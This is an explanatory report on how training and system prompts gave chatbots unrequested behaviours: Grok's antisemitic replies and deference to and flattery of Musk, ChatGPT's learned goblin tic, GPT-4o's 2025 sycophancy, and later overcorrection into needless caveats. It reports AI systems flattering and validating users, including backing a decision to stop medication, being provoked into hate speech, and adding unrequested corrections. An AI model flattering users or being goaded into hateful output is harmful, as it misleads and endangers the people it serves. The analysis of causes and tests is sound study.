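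By xAI's own account, it noticed bad replies on the morning of 8 July and "immediately began investigating", yet it left the bot running until 3:13 p.m. The company said it runs standard tests before any change to Grok on X, including tests against the range of personas found there, but did not explain how this update got past them. Afterwards, it deleted the attached instructions, reran simulations of the threads that had triggered the bad replies, and added further monitoring and pre-release checks, which it did not describe.

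### How an instruction about tone produces politics

The instruction to "reflect the tone" has no political content, but tone in writing depends largely on word choice and attitude, which are tied to a subject. If the people in a thread are sneering at Jews, a reply that matches their tone is likely to sneer at Jews too and to repeat the other posters' catchphrases and claims.

The instruction to sound human has a similar effect. Post-training gives a chatbot an assistant's manner, so it qualifies claims, corrects errors and sometimes refuses requests. Asking it to write like an ordinary X user probably weakens that manner and may make it refuse less often. The ban on repeating information also matters, because Grok had to add something to the post it was answering instead of just paraphrasing it. In a thread about a supposed Jewish "pattern", the obvious addition is another example.

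Each reply then becomes part of the thread, so when a user goads Grok again, the model matches a conversation that includes its own last remark. In the "GroKKK" exchange, a small example of this, Grok took the Ku Klux Klan joke from the taunt and extended it.

None of this fully explains the answer to "Who is this lady?" The screenshot was about women in the military, so matching its tone would not have led Grok to Jewish surnames or to Texas. But Grok can draw on other posts on X, and CBS News reports that several users thought it was taking information from far-right troll accounts. If Grok found the Steinberg account together with angry responses to it, its input included the flood story and the catchphrase. *No Grok No*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly attributes an answer about the Democratic Party, tentatively, to the sources Grok retrieved and not to the prompt.

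One of the eleven attached instructions may help explain why the floods came up at all. If any "news, backstory, or world event" was related to the post, Grok "must mention it". This comes close to ordering Grok to add unrequested material, but xAI did not list it among the instructions it blamed. Perhaps the line made no difference in the ablations. Or perhaps the testers were looking for what made replies hateful and could have overlooked a line that only made them go off topic.

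### What the competing explanations cover

xAI's explanation fits the timing of the worst replies, which came within the 16 hours that the update was live. It does not cover the film thread. Fast Company's *Inside Elon Musk's Grok* (2025) dates Grok's first reply there to Saturday, and MS NOW places the exchange about Jewish executives on the same weekend, before the update. The Daily Dot also mentions strange replies going back to 5 July.

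The word "deprecated" suggests that the instructions had been in use before. If so, Grok had presumably followed them without praising Hitler, or at least without anyone noticing. Something else must then have been different in July, such as the model, the new lines in the standing prompt, or the number of people trying to provoke Grok. xAI ruled out the model, but the ablations it described tested the wording of the instructions, so they would not show whether another model given the same lines would have behaved as badly.

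On 9 July, Musk offered a simpler explanation, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". This explains little beyond the replies that users set out to get. The person who asked about the woman in the screenshot, for example, was not manipulating anyone. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* quotes a later post in which Musk blamed "a system prompt regression that allowed people to manipulate Grok". Here he acknowledged a fault at xAI but still treated users as the source of the content. Users are sometimes the source, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026) reports that in August 2026 outsiders exploited a loophole to make Grok post offensive messages.

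Many early reports pointed instead to the published line about politically incorrect claims. xAI removed it on the day of the scandal, which made it an obvious candidate for the cause, and there is independent evidence that such lines affect Grok's political answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a test in which reporters used Grok's API to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time.

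With the May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but with the 6 July prompt it said that the left was associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy, though it still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A business version without the editorial instructions gave much more neutral answers.

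The test shows that a few sentences in a prompt can shift a model's politics. Because its questions asked for political judgements, it cannot show that the same sentences produce unrequested remarks, let alone praise of Hitler. The prompt edit may also have come too late to explain Grok's first reply about films. If Fast Company and NPR are both right, the reply came on Saturday and the edit on Sunday. The live prompt may have changed before the public copy did, or xAI may have altered something else when Musk announced the improvement on Friday.

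xAI's later conduct suggests that it did not consider the published line dangerous. According to The Decoder, the company restored a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers on 15 July. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found the permission in the prompt for Grok 4, the model that xAI had launched on 9 July. The Verge Today notes that the lines xAI blamed were separate from those added to the public prompt, although readers could easily confuse "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" with a licence for politically incorrect claims.

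The three explanations are compatible, and together they fit the evidence better than any one does alone. The weekend's changes would explain the first signs, the attached instructions would explain the sudden deterioration on Tuesday, and provocation would explain the most extreme replies. Whatever xAI changed on or before 5 July remains unexplained. Two of Grok's replies referred to a cause, but neither is good evidence of it. One reply to a user, quoted in The Hill's *Musk faces mess with antisemitic AI posts*, included the claim that "Elon's recent tweaks just dialed down the woke filters". The other attributed the problem to "an earlier model iteration", which contradicts xAI's account.

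### Grok and its owner

The prompt changes had followed Musk's public complaints, so people were already watching for his influence when Grok 4 appeared. They soon noticed that it looked up his opinions. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that when Simon Willison asked Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and cited his position in its visible reasoning. Other users saw similar searches for questions about abortion and immigration, but a question about the best type of mango produced none.

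The published prompt did not instruct Grok to consult Musk's views, and it called for sources representing all parties on contentious topics. Willison thought Grok used Musk's views as a guide to its own because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. When users asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, it gave a longer answer with arguments on both sides.

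xAI largely agreed with Willison. In the statement of 15 July that Willison (2025) quotes, the company said that when users asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion and then looked for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI added a line to the prompt requiring "independent analysis". It had already promised a fix to the underlying model, which implies that the deference came at least partly from training. The users had asked for opinions, so the opinions were not insertions, but nobody had asked for Musk's. MS NOW found an odder case from earlier that month, in which a user asked about Musk's contact with the financier Jeffrey Epstein and Grok answered in the first person, as though it were Musk.

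According to the same statement, users who asked Grok for its surname sometimes got "MechaHitler" because the model had no surname, searched the web and found the meme about what it had done the week before. Deleting the original replies had not removed them from the material Grok could retrieve.

In November 2025, Grok praised Musk so extravagantly that users made a game of it. CNews' *Il est plus en forme que LeBron James* (2025) reports that Grok described him as fitter overall than the basketball player LeBron James, ranked him among the ten greatest minds in history, and wrote that he could beat the boxer Mike Tyson. Avaz's *Mask* adds that Grok called him funnier than the comedian Jerry Seinfeld and wrote that he would likely rise from the dead faster than Jesus. Many of the replies later disappeared from X.

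Grok appears to have given these answers to users who asked for comparisons, so its praise of Musk was slanted but on topic. On 20 November, Musk wrote that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok into saying "absurdly positive things about me". Some users probably did choose absurd questions, which would explain why the comparisons were ridiculous but not why Musk kept winning them. Asking the same questions about another billionaire would help distinguish a general tendency to flatter from a bias toward Musk.

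Musk's promotion of Grok shows which requested answers he likes. In February 2026, he posted side-by-side screenshots in which Grok 4.2 was the only chatbot to answer "No" when asked whether the United States was built on stolen land. He called this "BASED" and the other answers "weak sauce", according to Newsmax's *Musk* (2026). Because he chose the screenshots, they are better evidence of his aims than of how Grok usually answers.

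Grok has also criticised Musk. NPR recalls that it once said he deserved capital punishment. *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) describes a more recent example. On 8 November 2026, Musk responded on X to a meme that played down the Atlantic slave trade. A user asked Grok whether Musk was replying to a Nazi account. Grok said yes, quoted posts in which the account had praised Nazis, and later added that Musk had replied to it and shared its posts several times before.

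Grok made this criticism in answer to a user's direct question, though the headline suggests that Grok volunteered it. The exchange and Grok's earlier answers about misinformation on X are evidence against the idea that Grok always protects its owner. But the exchange is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because Musk himself had tagged Grok to ask whether the meme's claims were true, and Grok had replied that they were "mostly accurate".

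## ChatGPT's goblins, 2025 to 2026

xAI blamed Grok's outbursts on text that people or software had put in front of the model. OpenAI traced ChatGPT's goblins to training. Over several versions between late 2025 and the spring of 2026, the chatbot increasingly described things as goblins, gremlins and other creatures in answers that had nothing to do with fantasy. Mother Jones (2026) collects some of the phrases that users reported, including "sensible little goblin" and "ovens are filthy little goblins".

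ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins is the best-documented case of an insertion that a model learned in training. It was a verbal habit, not an opinion. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need". A goblin in an answer about ovens fits that definition and is also a minor editorial insertion, much like a stray joke, but a goblin in an answer about a fantasy game is neither a tic nor an insertion.

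Nearly everything known about the cause comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a post-mortem dated 29 April.

### From GPT-5.1 to the Nerdy personality

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. The company began checking for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to add them to the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

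A rise of 175% means the word became 2.75 times as common, but OpenAI did not give the starting rate. The rise could have been from 4 to 11 mentions per 100,000 answers, or from 4 to 11 per 100. Antena 3's *ChatGPT nu mai are voie să vorbească despre goblini, porumbei sau ratoni*, a Romanian report based on BBC coverage, also cautions that large increases may amount to few responses. OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming at the time.

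The habit grew more obvious with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that some users saw the word in "almost every conversation". A second internal analysis found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. The personality's system prompt described the model as an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and required it to "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

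Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. To compare the rates, imagine 100,000 responses containing 1,000 mentions in total:

- Nerdy: 2,500 responses with 667 mentions, or 0.267 mentions per response.
- Everything else: 97,500 responses with 333 mentions, or 0.00342 mentions per response.
- Ratio: 0.267 ÷ 0.00342 ≈ 78.

The rate of goblin mentions per response was therefore about 78 times as high with the Nerdy personality as without it. The totals are invented, but any other totals would give the same ratio. The ratio does not isolate the effect of training, because the Nerdy prompt also invites whimsy, and people who choose a nerdy personality may talk about goblins more than most. One response can also contain several mentions, so the share of Nerdy responses that mentioned goblins may have been lower than the rate suggests.

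### The reward signal

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to go through answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning and compare those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. Comparing answers to the same task matters because a task about fantasy games would prompt mentions of goblins whatever the reward.

The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score answers that mentioned creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets that the company audited. OpenAI does not report how large the scoring advantage was or how many datasets it audited, though there must have been at least 21 to produce that percentage.

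The audit does not show whether the reward favoured the word "goblin" or the style of the answers containing it. Those answers were probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward may have favoured that playfulness. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with "nuisance" in otherwise identical answers and scoring them again, but it reports no such test. The distinction hardly matters for how the habit spread, because training reinforces the whole of a high-scoring answer. It matters more for the repair, because if the reward favoured playfulness in general, another whimsical word could replace "goblin".

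It is also unclear who or what gave the scores. Mother Jones says human evaluators gave them, but OpenAI mentions only a reward signal, which could equally have come from a second model grading answers against a description of the personality.

A reward can only reinforce words that a model already writes, so ChatGPT must have occasionally mentioned goblins before the reward took effect. OpenAI does not explain where those first mentions came from, but programmers' slang is one plausible source. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* recalled that older technical writing used "gremlin" for mysterious faults, and one quoted a Unix manual in which "a gnome deep in the system" collects what the user types.

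### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the reward only in training under the Nerdy prompt, but it found that mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same relative proportion without the prompt as training progressed. For example, if the rate with the prompt tripled from 1 in 100 answers to 3 in 100, the rate without it might have tripled from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, and most users would still have seen few goblins.

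According to OpenAI, a feedback loop can then strengthen the habit. Training rewards playful answers, some of which contain the word "goblin", so the model uses the word more often in the answers it produces later in training. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate them. If the examples don't include the Nerdy prompt, the model learns to use the word without that prompt too.

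When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

The comparison with and without the Nerdy prompt shows that the habit did not depend on the prompt being present when the model answered, but it does not show that Nerdy training caused the rise elsewhere. Another change in training that made the model more whimsical everywhere would also have raised both rates. OpenAI writes only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from Nerdy training. A cleaner test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the Nerdy reward, and compare ordinary answers from the two. It would also help to know how much of the spread came directly from reinforcement learning and how much from reused answers. Bogdanovici's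 *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* lists this among the gaps in OpenAI's account, along with missing absolute rates and confidence intervals.

In an independent experiment, described in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models on ordinary requests whose answers always mentioned a goblin. They trained each model under one fixed system prompt, then tested it under many others. One of the training prompts was the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt.

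The table gives the share of answers that mentioned a goblin in one set of these tests.

| Training | Under the persona prompt used in training | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| No system prompt first, then persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

A model that learned to mention goblins only through training under a persona prompt mentioned them almost exclusively under that prompt. In a model that already mentioned goblins in its ordinary answers, the same training raised the rate under other prompts by about 22 percentage points. This fits the feedback loop well. A habit can stay within one persona at first, but once reused answers have made it part of the model's default behavior, rewarding it in one persona also increases it under other prompts.

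However, the experiment used only supervised fine-tuning, and its models are much smaller than ChatGPT's, so it doesn't settle what happened at OpenAI. Reinforcement learning might spread a habit from a persona more readily. The training prompt also made a large difference. When Zhao and colleagues trained one of the models under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under other prompts. In general, habits spread further when the training prompt left the model closer to its default behaviour, as measured from its internal activity before fine-tuning.

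The same researchers reduced the habit's spread to other prompts by adding a penalty whenever training moved the model's answers without a system prompt away from its original ones. Goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly.

### The remedies and GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. If its former users then saw goblins mentioned at the ordinary rate, that step alone would have removed about two-thirds of all goblin mentions. OpenAI reports a drop in GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered out training examples that contained them.

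These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. ChatGPT never offered GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, yet the model used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 had, so the Nerdy prompt could not have been the immediate cause.

OpenAI employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. Futurism's *Creature Feature* describes similar reports from users, including one who said Codex had called a bug fix a "goblin with a flashlight". OpenAI responded with an instruction: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request (Willison, 2026). The ban appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk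 About Goblins'*, which quotes Ars Technica. The instructions also call for a tone that matches the model's personality, as the passage reproduced in Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* shows.

The public learned of the ban before OpenAI explained it, because the company publishes Codex's instructions on GitHub. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, reasoned that companies keep such prompts short, so the model would mention goblins a lot without the ban. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes his comment, and OpenAI's account supported his reasoning. Other people suspected a publicity stunt, which an OpenAI researcher denied, according to Antena 3. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, joked that GPT-6 would have "extra goblins", which did not help dispel that suspicion.

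The instruction suppresses the words in Codex without changing the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command that deletes every line containing "goblins" from the instructions before starting Codex. The company offered it as a joke for people who wanted the creatures back, but anyone can use it to compare the model's behavior with and without the ban.

### Objections to OpenAI's account

Some critics called the fix superficial, arguing that OpenAI had only removed a symptom of a training process whose effects it did not understand. The criticism is fair for the Codex instruction, which only hides the habit, but less so for the removal of the reward that OpenAI says caused it. Filtering the data falls in between, because a word filter catches only the tics that somebody has already noticed. Bogdanovici predicts that if the goblins are removed, the model will develop another stylistic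 marker.

OpenAI answers part of this objection by pointing to new tools it built during the investigation to audit model behaviour. But it published its post-mortem before releasing any model trained with all the changes, so the post-mortem contains no evidence that the changes worked.

Users noticed the habit before OpenAI did. Gizmodo put the first sightings at least a year before the post-mortem, and some people date them to April 2025, seven months before GPT-5.1. Sightings in April would predate GPT-5 itself, which counts against a popular theory that the model picked up the word from a technology blogger who later nicknamed GPT-5 his "research goblin". OpenAI concedes that the pattern may have started before November, but does not say when it began training with the Nerdy reward, so outsiders can't tell whether the reward started the habit or amplified an existing one.

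*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, written before OpenAI's explanation, reports a small test that found few mentions of goblins. The author asked five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, several short questions ten times each. When asked for a creature beginning with G, with no system prompt, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. Only GPT-5.2 answered "goblin", in half of its runs. A question about fantasy and adventure produced two goblin mentions in 50 answers, both from older models. The author took this as evidence against a training artefact and suspected that coding personas caused ChatGPT's goblin mentions.

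The test is too small and too unlike the reported behaviour to support that conclusion. Users complained about metaphors in ordinary answers, but most of the test questions asked for a single word. If a model mentions a goblin in 1 answer out of 100, ten answers will contain none about 90% of the time. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* itself includes better evidence of the habit from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Arena plotted the use of creature words across GPT models in its own traffic and noted that it had not told GPT-5.5 to avoid them. The plot supports the claim that the model had the habit, but it doesn't show that the reward caused it.

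When asked in the small test whether goblins were good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "bad" in all ten runs without a system prompt and "good" in all ten with the Codex instructions. The instructions are long, so the lines about goblins may not have caused the change. Still, the result shows that a prompt written for programming can reverse a model's answer on a subject that has little to do with programming.

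### The GPT-6 models

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 in September 2026. It reached all ChatGPT users in October, according to Ubergizmo's *ChatGPT Adds GPT-6 For Everyone, Featuring Dynamic Maps And Diagrams* (2026). There is no known published count of creature words in the GPT-6 models, and no known wave of complaints like the one in April. Wu and colleagues, whose review covers the period up to 1 October 2026, found few comparable measurements of verbal habits in the newest models.

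The lack of complaints is weak evidence that the habit is gone. Users overlook it when it is rare, and an instruction like the one in Codex could hide it in a product without removing it from the model. A proper check would be to send the same everyday questions to GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 without any system prompt, thousands of times each, and compare how often the habit appears.

OpenAI's published advice on the new models concerns other problems. Its list of behaviours observed in GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model, starts with a tendency to stop and ask the user a question. Wu and colleagues describe a September note on GPT-6 Sol and Luna that covers stock terminology, awkward phrasing and low-value detail. Users still complain about formulaic prose, but they also did before the goblins, so these complaints don't confirm Bogdanovici's prediction that a new marker would replace the old one.

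### From goblins to political opinions

The same mechanism could produce habits other than mentioning creatures. Rewarding a blunt, irreverent personality could favour sneers at politicians, and reusing those answers in training could spread the sneers to the ordinary chatbot.

Some evidence suggests that attitudes spread more easily than words. Zhao and colleagues also trained models to praise users who had solved a maths problem correctly, then showed the models wrong solutions. After training under persona prompts alone, the models approved the wrong solution in 67.1% of cases under those prompts and 46.1% under others. The goblin rate under other prompts had been only 0.4%. The contrast is probably exaggerated, because a model without this training almost never mentions goblins unprompted but may already approve some wrong answers. Flattery has also spread in a real product, ChatGPT,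 and OpenAI had to withdraw an overly flattering update in April 2025.

Training for tone can also change the substance of answers. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. The warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on consequential tasks and affirmed false beliefs more often. Neither experiment tested political opinions.

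Training might discourage political opinions more than it discouraged mentions of goblins. Graders had little reason to mark down a goblin, but they may mark down an opinion they dislike. That protection fails when the graders share the opinion or a grading model favors it, because the remark may then look like good sense.

An opinion would also be harder to find. OpenAI searched for two words and counted the results, but an opinion can be worded in any number of ways, or consist only in the choice of which fact to mention. It would appear mostly in answers on related subjects, where it would be less noticeable than a goblin in advice about ovens. Opinions would also be harder to remove from the training data. OpenAI could filter out examples containing "goblin" and lose very little, but a company that filtered out every example containing an opinion would also lose the answers to people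 who had asked for one.

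## ChatGPT's unrequested praise, correction and opinion

A year before OpenAI explained ChatGPT's goblins, it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then one of the chatbot's main models, because the model flattered people. Users later complained about needless caveats, and in October 2026 OpenAI was reducing flattery again. Praise and correction are harder to train away than goblins because they belong in some answers.

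### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished on Friday. It watched early reactions over the weekend, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage, and on Monday started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This timeline comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second and longer of its two accounts. The flattery came from training, although it appeared as suddenly as if OpenAI had edited the system prompt.

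*Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, complained of "absurd, unearned praise" that portrayed users as brilliant, visionary or even divine. Infobae (2026) describes screenshots in which the chatbot praised whatever people typed, and a Reddit user who said that ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine. These are individual reports, but OpenAI confirmed the general pattern and added that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

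A chatbot that calls someone a visionary before shortening their paragraph is adding praise they didn't request. If a user asks for a judgement of a bad business plan and the chatbot calls it brilliant, the problem is a poor answer. The same training can produce both, and the second may do more harm. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) compares OpenAI's statements on sycophancy with its actions. It was a response to an article by the reporter Kashmir Hill about people sent "spiraling" by a chatbot's answers.

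### How ratings became praise

ChatGPT users can rate a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down. OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with the chatbot change over time. This led to "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers.

According to the second account, OpenAI combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning. They cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it, among other things. The weight of each signal affects what the model learns. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

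To see how this can happen, suppose a plain answer scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8.

- With 10% of the weight on ratings, the plain answer wins, 0.68 to 0.62.
- With 30% of the weight on ratings, the flattering answer wins, 0.66 to 0.64.

At 25%, training starts to make the flattering answer more likely, although neither answer has changed and the primary signal still scores the plain one higher. The example also shows how changes that look harmless individually can do damage together. If two new signals both rewarded flattery and each had 15% of the weight, the plain answer would stay ahead when developers tested them separately but fall behind when they combined them.

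Ratings favour flattery partly because people give them before they see the consequences. A user who reads that a business plan is brilliant may click thumbs up immediately and lose money on the plan months later, but the reward signal includes only the click.

OpenAI called its explanation of the flattery an early assessment and wrote that several changes "may have played a part", including ones to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and to the freshness of its data. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, although the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI did not publish the weights, the rate of flattery before and after the update, or an ablation that removed only the ratings signal. The ratings are a plausible cause, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery they produced.

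Willison (2025) criticised the first account as "relatively thin" but welcomed the second, comparing it to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

### Why testing did not stop the release

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. Its automated evaluations "generally looked good", but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company was researching related subjects, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet made that research part of the release process.

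OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how two versions perform with real users. The results were positive, but OpenAI's A/B tests rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The update had trained the model partly on ratings, so the flaw this produced was also likely to improve its results in a test that counted ratings. An independent test would have had to measure something else, such as whether the model still pointed out a mistake when the user seemed proud of the work.

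The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI promised to block releases over problems with personality or behaviour even when A/B results look good, to add sycophancy tests to its release process, and to test some updates on volunteers first. It also promised to announce even subtle changes. It had not actively announced this update because it expected users to notice little difference.

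### The opposite complaint

Less than a year later, OpenAI responded to complaints about unwanted caution. On 3 March 2026, it announced that GPT-5.3 Instant, a ChatGPT model built for quick replies, would reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" that interrupted conversations, and said the update "directly reflects user feedback". Two weeks later, OpenAI also cut back on teasers such as "You'll never believe…" that invite the user to keep chatting.

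The announcement shows that users complained and that OpenAI took them seriously. Readers cannot tell from it how many answers contained a needless caveat, because OpenAI published no rate and people are more likely to report an irritating answer than an ordinary one.

A correction is most clearly an unrequested addition when it answers a position the user never took. For example, a user might ask which vaccines a trip to Kenya requires and get a reply that opens by explaining that vaccines do not cause autism. That is true, but the travel advice does not need it, and including it implies, unflatteringly, that the user might believe otherwise. If the user had written that they planned to skip the vaccines for fear of autism, the same correction would be the most important part of the answer.

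The model has to judge which of these situations it is in, usually from a few words. Training against flattery can make it object too often. Developers want the model to stop agreeing with mistakes, so they reward answers that disagree. If some of those disagreements were unnecessary, or if too few of the training examples contain messages with nothing to correct, the model may learn to include an objection in most answers.

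Even a modest overcorrection would be noticeable, because most messages contain no mistake. For example, if 500 of 10,000 messages contain a factual error, a lenient model that corrects 40% of the errors and wrongly "corrects" 1% of the other messages makes 200 needed corrections and 95 needless ones. If training against flattery raises those rates to 80% and 5%, the model makes 400 needed corrections and 475 needless ones. It then catches twice as many mistakes, but more than half of its corrections are needless, so users who complain about lecturing and researchers who find the model more honest could both be right.

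OpenAI has not said that its work against sycophancy caused the needless caveats, and there are other possible causes. In October 2025, OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant to detect signs of mental and emotional distress more accurately, calm such conversations and point people to crisis services when appropriate. Later that month, it added guidance on delusions and mania to its published rules, asking the model to acknowledge feelings without reinforcing false or harmful ideas. Both changes address dangers like those of the April update, but a model that mistakes frustration for distress will offer unwanted reassurance. Ordinary safety training, which teaches models to add warnings, could have a similar effect.

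### Adjusting the tone in 2026

OpenAI announced several changes to ChatGPT's manner in 2026. The first five entries in the table come from its release notes. The August entry combines OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) with a company statement in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT enables unlimited chats on free accounts and upgrades to newer models*. The October wording comes from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of the company's announcements.

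| Date in 2026 | Model | Announced change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, with a tone better adapted to context |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats and dead ends |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers, better tone in follow-ups |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural, with fewer overlong answers |
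| 6 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | More focused, with corrections where agreement would not be useful |
| 29 October | GPT-6 Luna | More concise and less flattering |

The company reduced caveats in March, advertised corrections in August and reduced flattery in October. This pattern would be expected if neither fault had a permanent fix and each new model had to be adjusted again. However, the entries concern different models, so they don't show repeated reversals in a single model. Some of the changes are also compatible, since a chatbot can be both conversational and measured.

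More specific feedback might help, because a thumbs down does not show whether a statement was false or true but unwelcome. When users flag a factual error, developers have something to check. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors and reported 37.3% fewer inaccuracies, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Other companies face the same choice. Anthropic has described character traits that it uses to train Claude, including that the chatbot's role is "to inform, not to guide personal development or challenge existing beliefs". This is a sensible way to prevent lecturing, but a model that applied it to every belief would also fail to address the traveller's fear of vaccines.

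### The GPT-6 Luna update

OpenAI's October 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna shows that changing a chatbot's manner can also change its accuracy. Luna is the model behind ChatGPT's free and low-cost Go plans. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, it reached those plans on 8 October, a day after the paid plans began to receive a different model, GPT-6 Sol. On 29 October, OpenAI updated Luna to give shorter answers with less flattery. The update also applied to people who use ChatGPT without signing in, while Plus and Pro subscribers would get the updated model only after reaching their message limits.

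The new version of Luna gave answers averaging 5,289 characters on one set of medical questions, 81% longer than the 2,920 averaged by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna, according to *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The same report says the new model scored 0.734, down from 0.927, on a test of whether it encourages teenagers to depend on it emotionally, where higher scores are better.

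The update shortened the answers but made them less reliable. Infobae, citing OpenAI's safety document, reports that the 29 October version had higher factual error rates than the 7 October version on all six of the company's measures. The later version still had lower error rates than GPT-5.6 Luna, which free users had before October. OpenAI showed the six results only in a chart, without exact figures, but it published figures for its tests on health questions.

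| Test | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |
| Average answer length, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |

Every score fell (higher is better), while the answers became about 12% shorter. The new MentalHealthBench score has a standard error, a measure of random uncertainty, of about 0.97 points. If the old score was equally uncertain, the drop of about three points is a little over twice the standard error of the difference, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

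The factual error rates are harder to interpret without knowing how OpenAI calculated them. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, one of them wrong, and the update removes four true ones. The error rate per claim rises from 5% to 6.25%, although the model has made no new mistake. If OpenAI counted errors per answer, shorter answers should have contained fewer errors, and a rise would be more worrying. The main health score already adjusts for length and still fell, which suggests that the decline is not just an effect of counting.

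It is also unclear whether shortening the answers or removing the flattery caused Luna to make more errors. In an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, models trained to sound warmer made more errors, which might suggest that a less flattering Luna would make fewer. Training for brevity may have removed qualifications and checks that kept answers accurate. OpenAI could separate the two effects by training one version only to give shorter answers and another only to flatter less.

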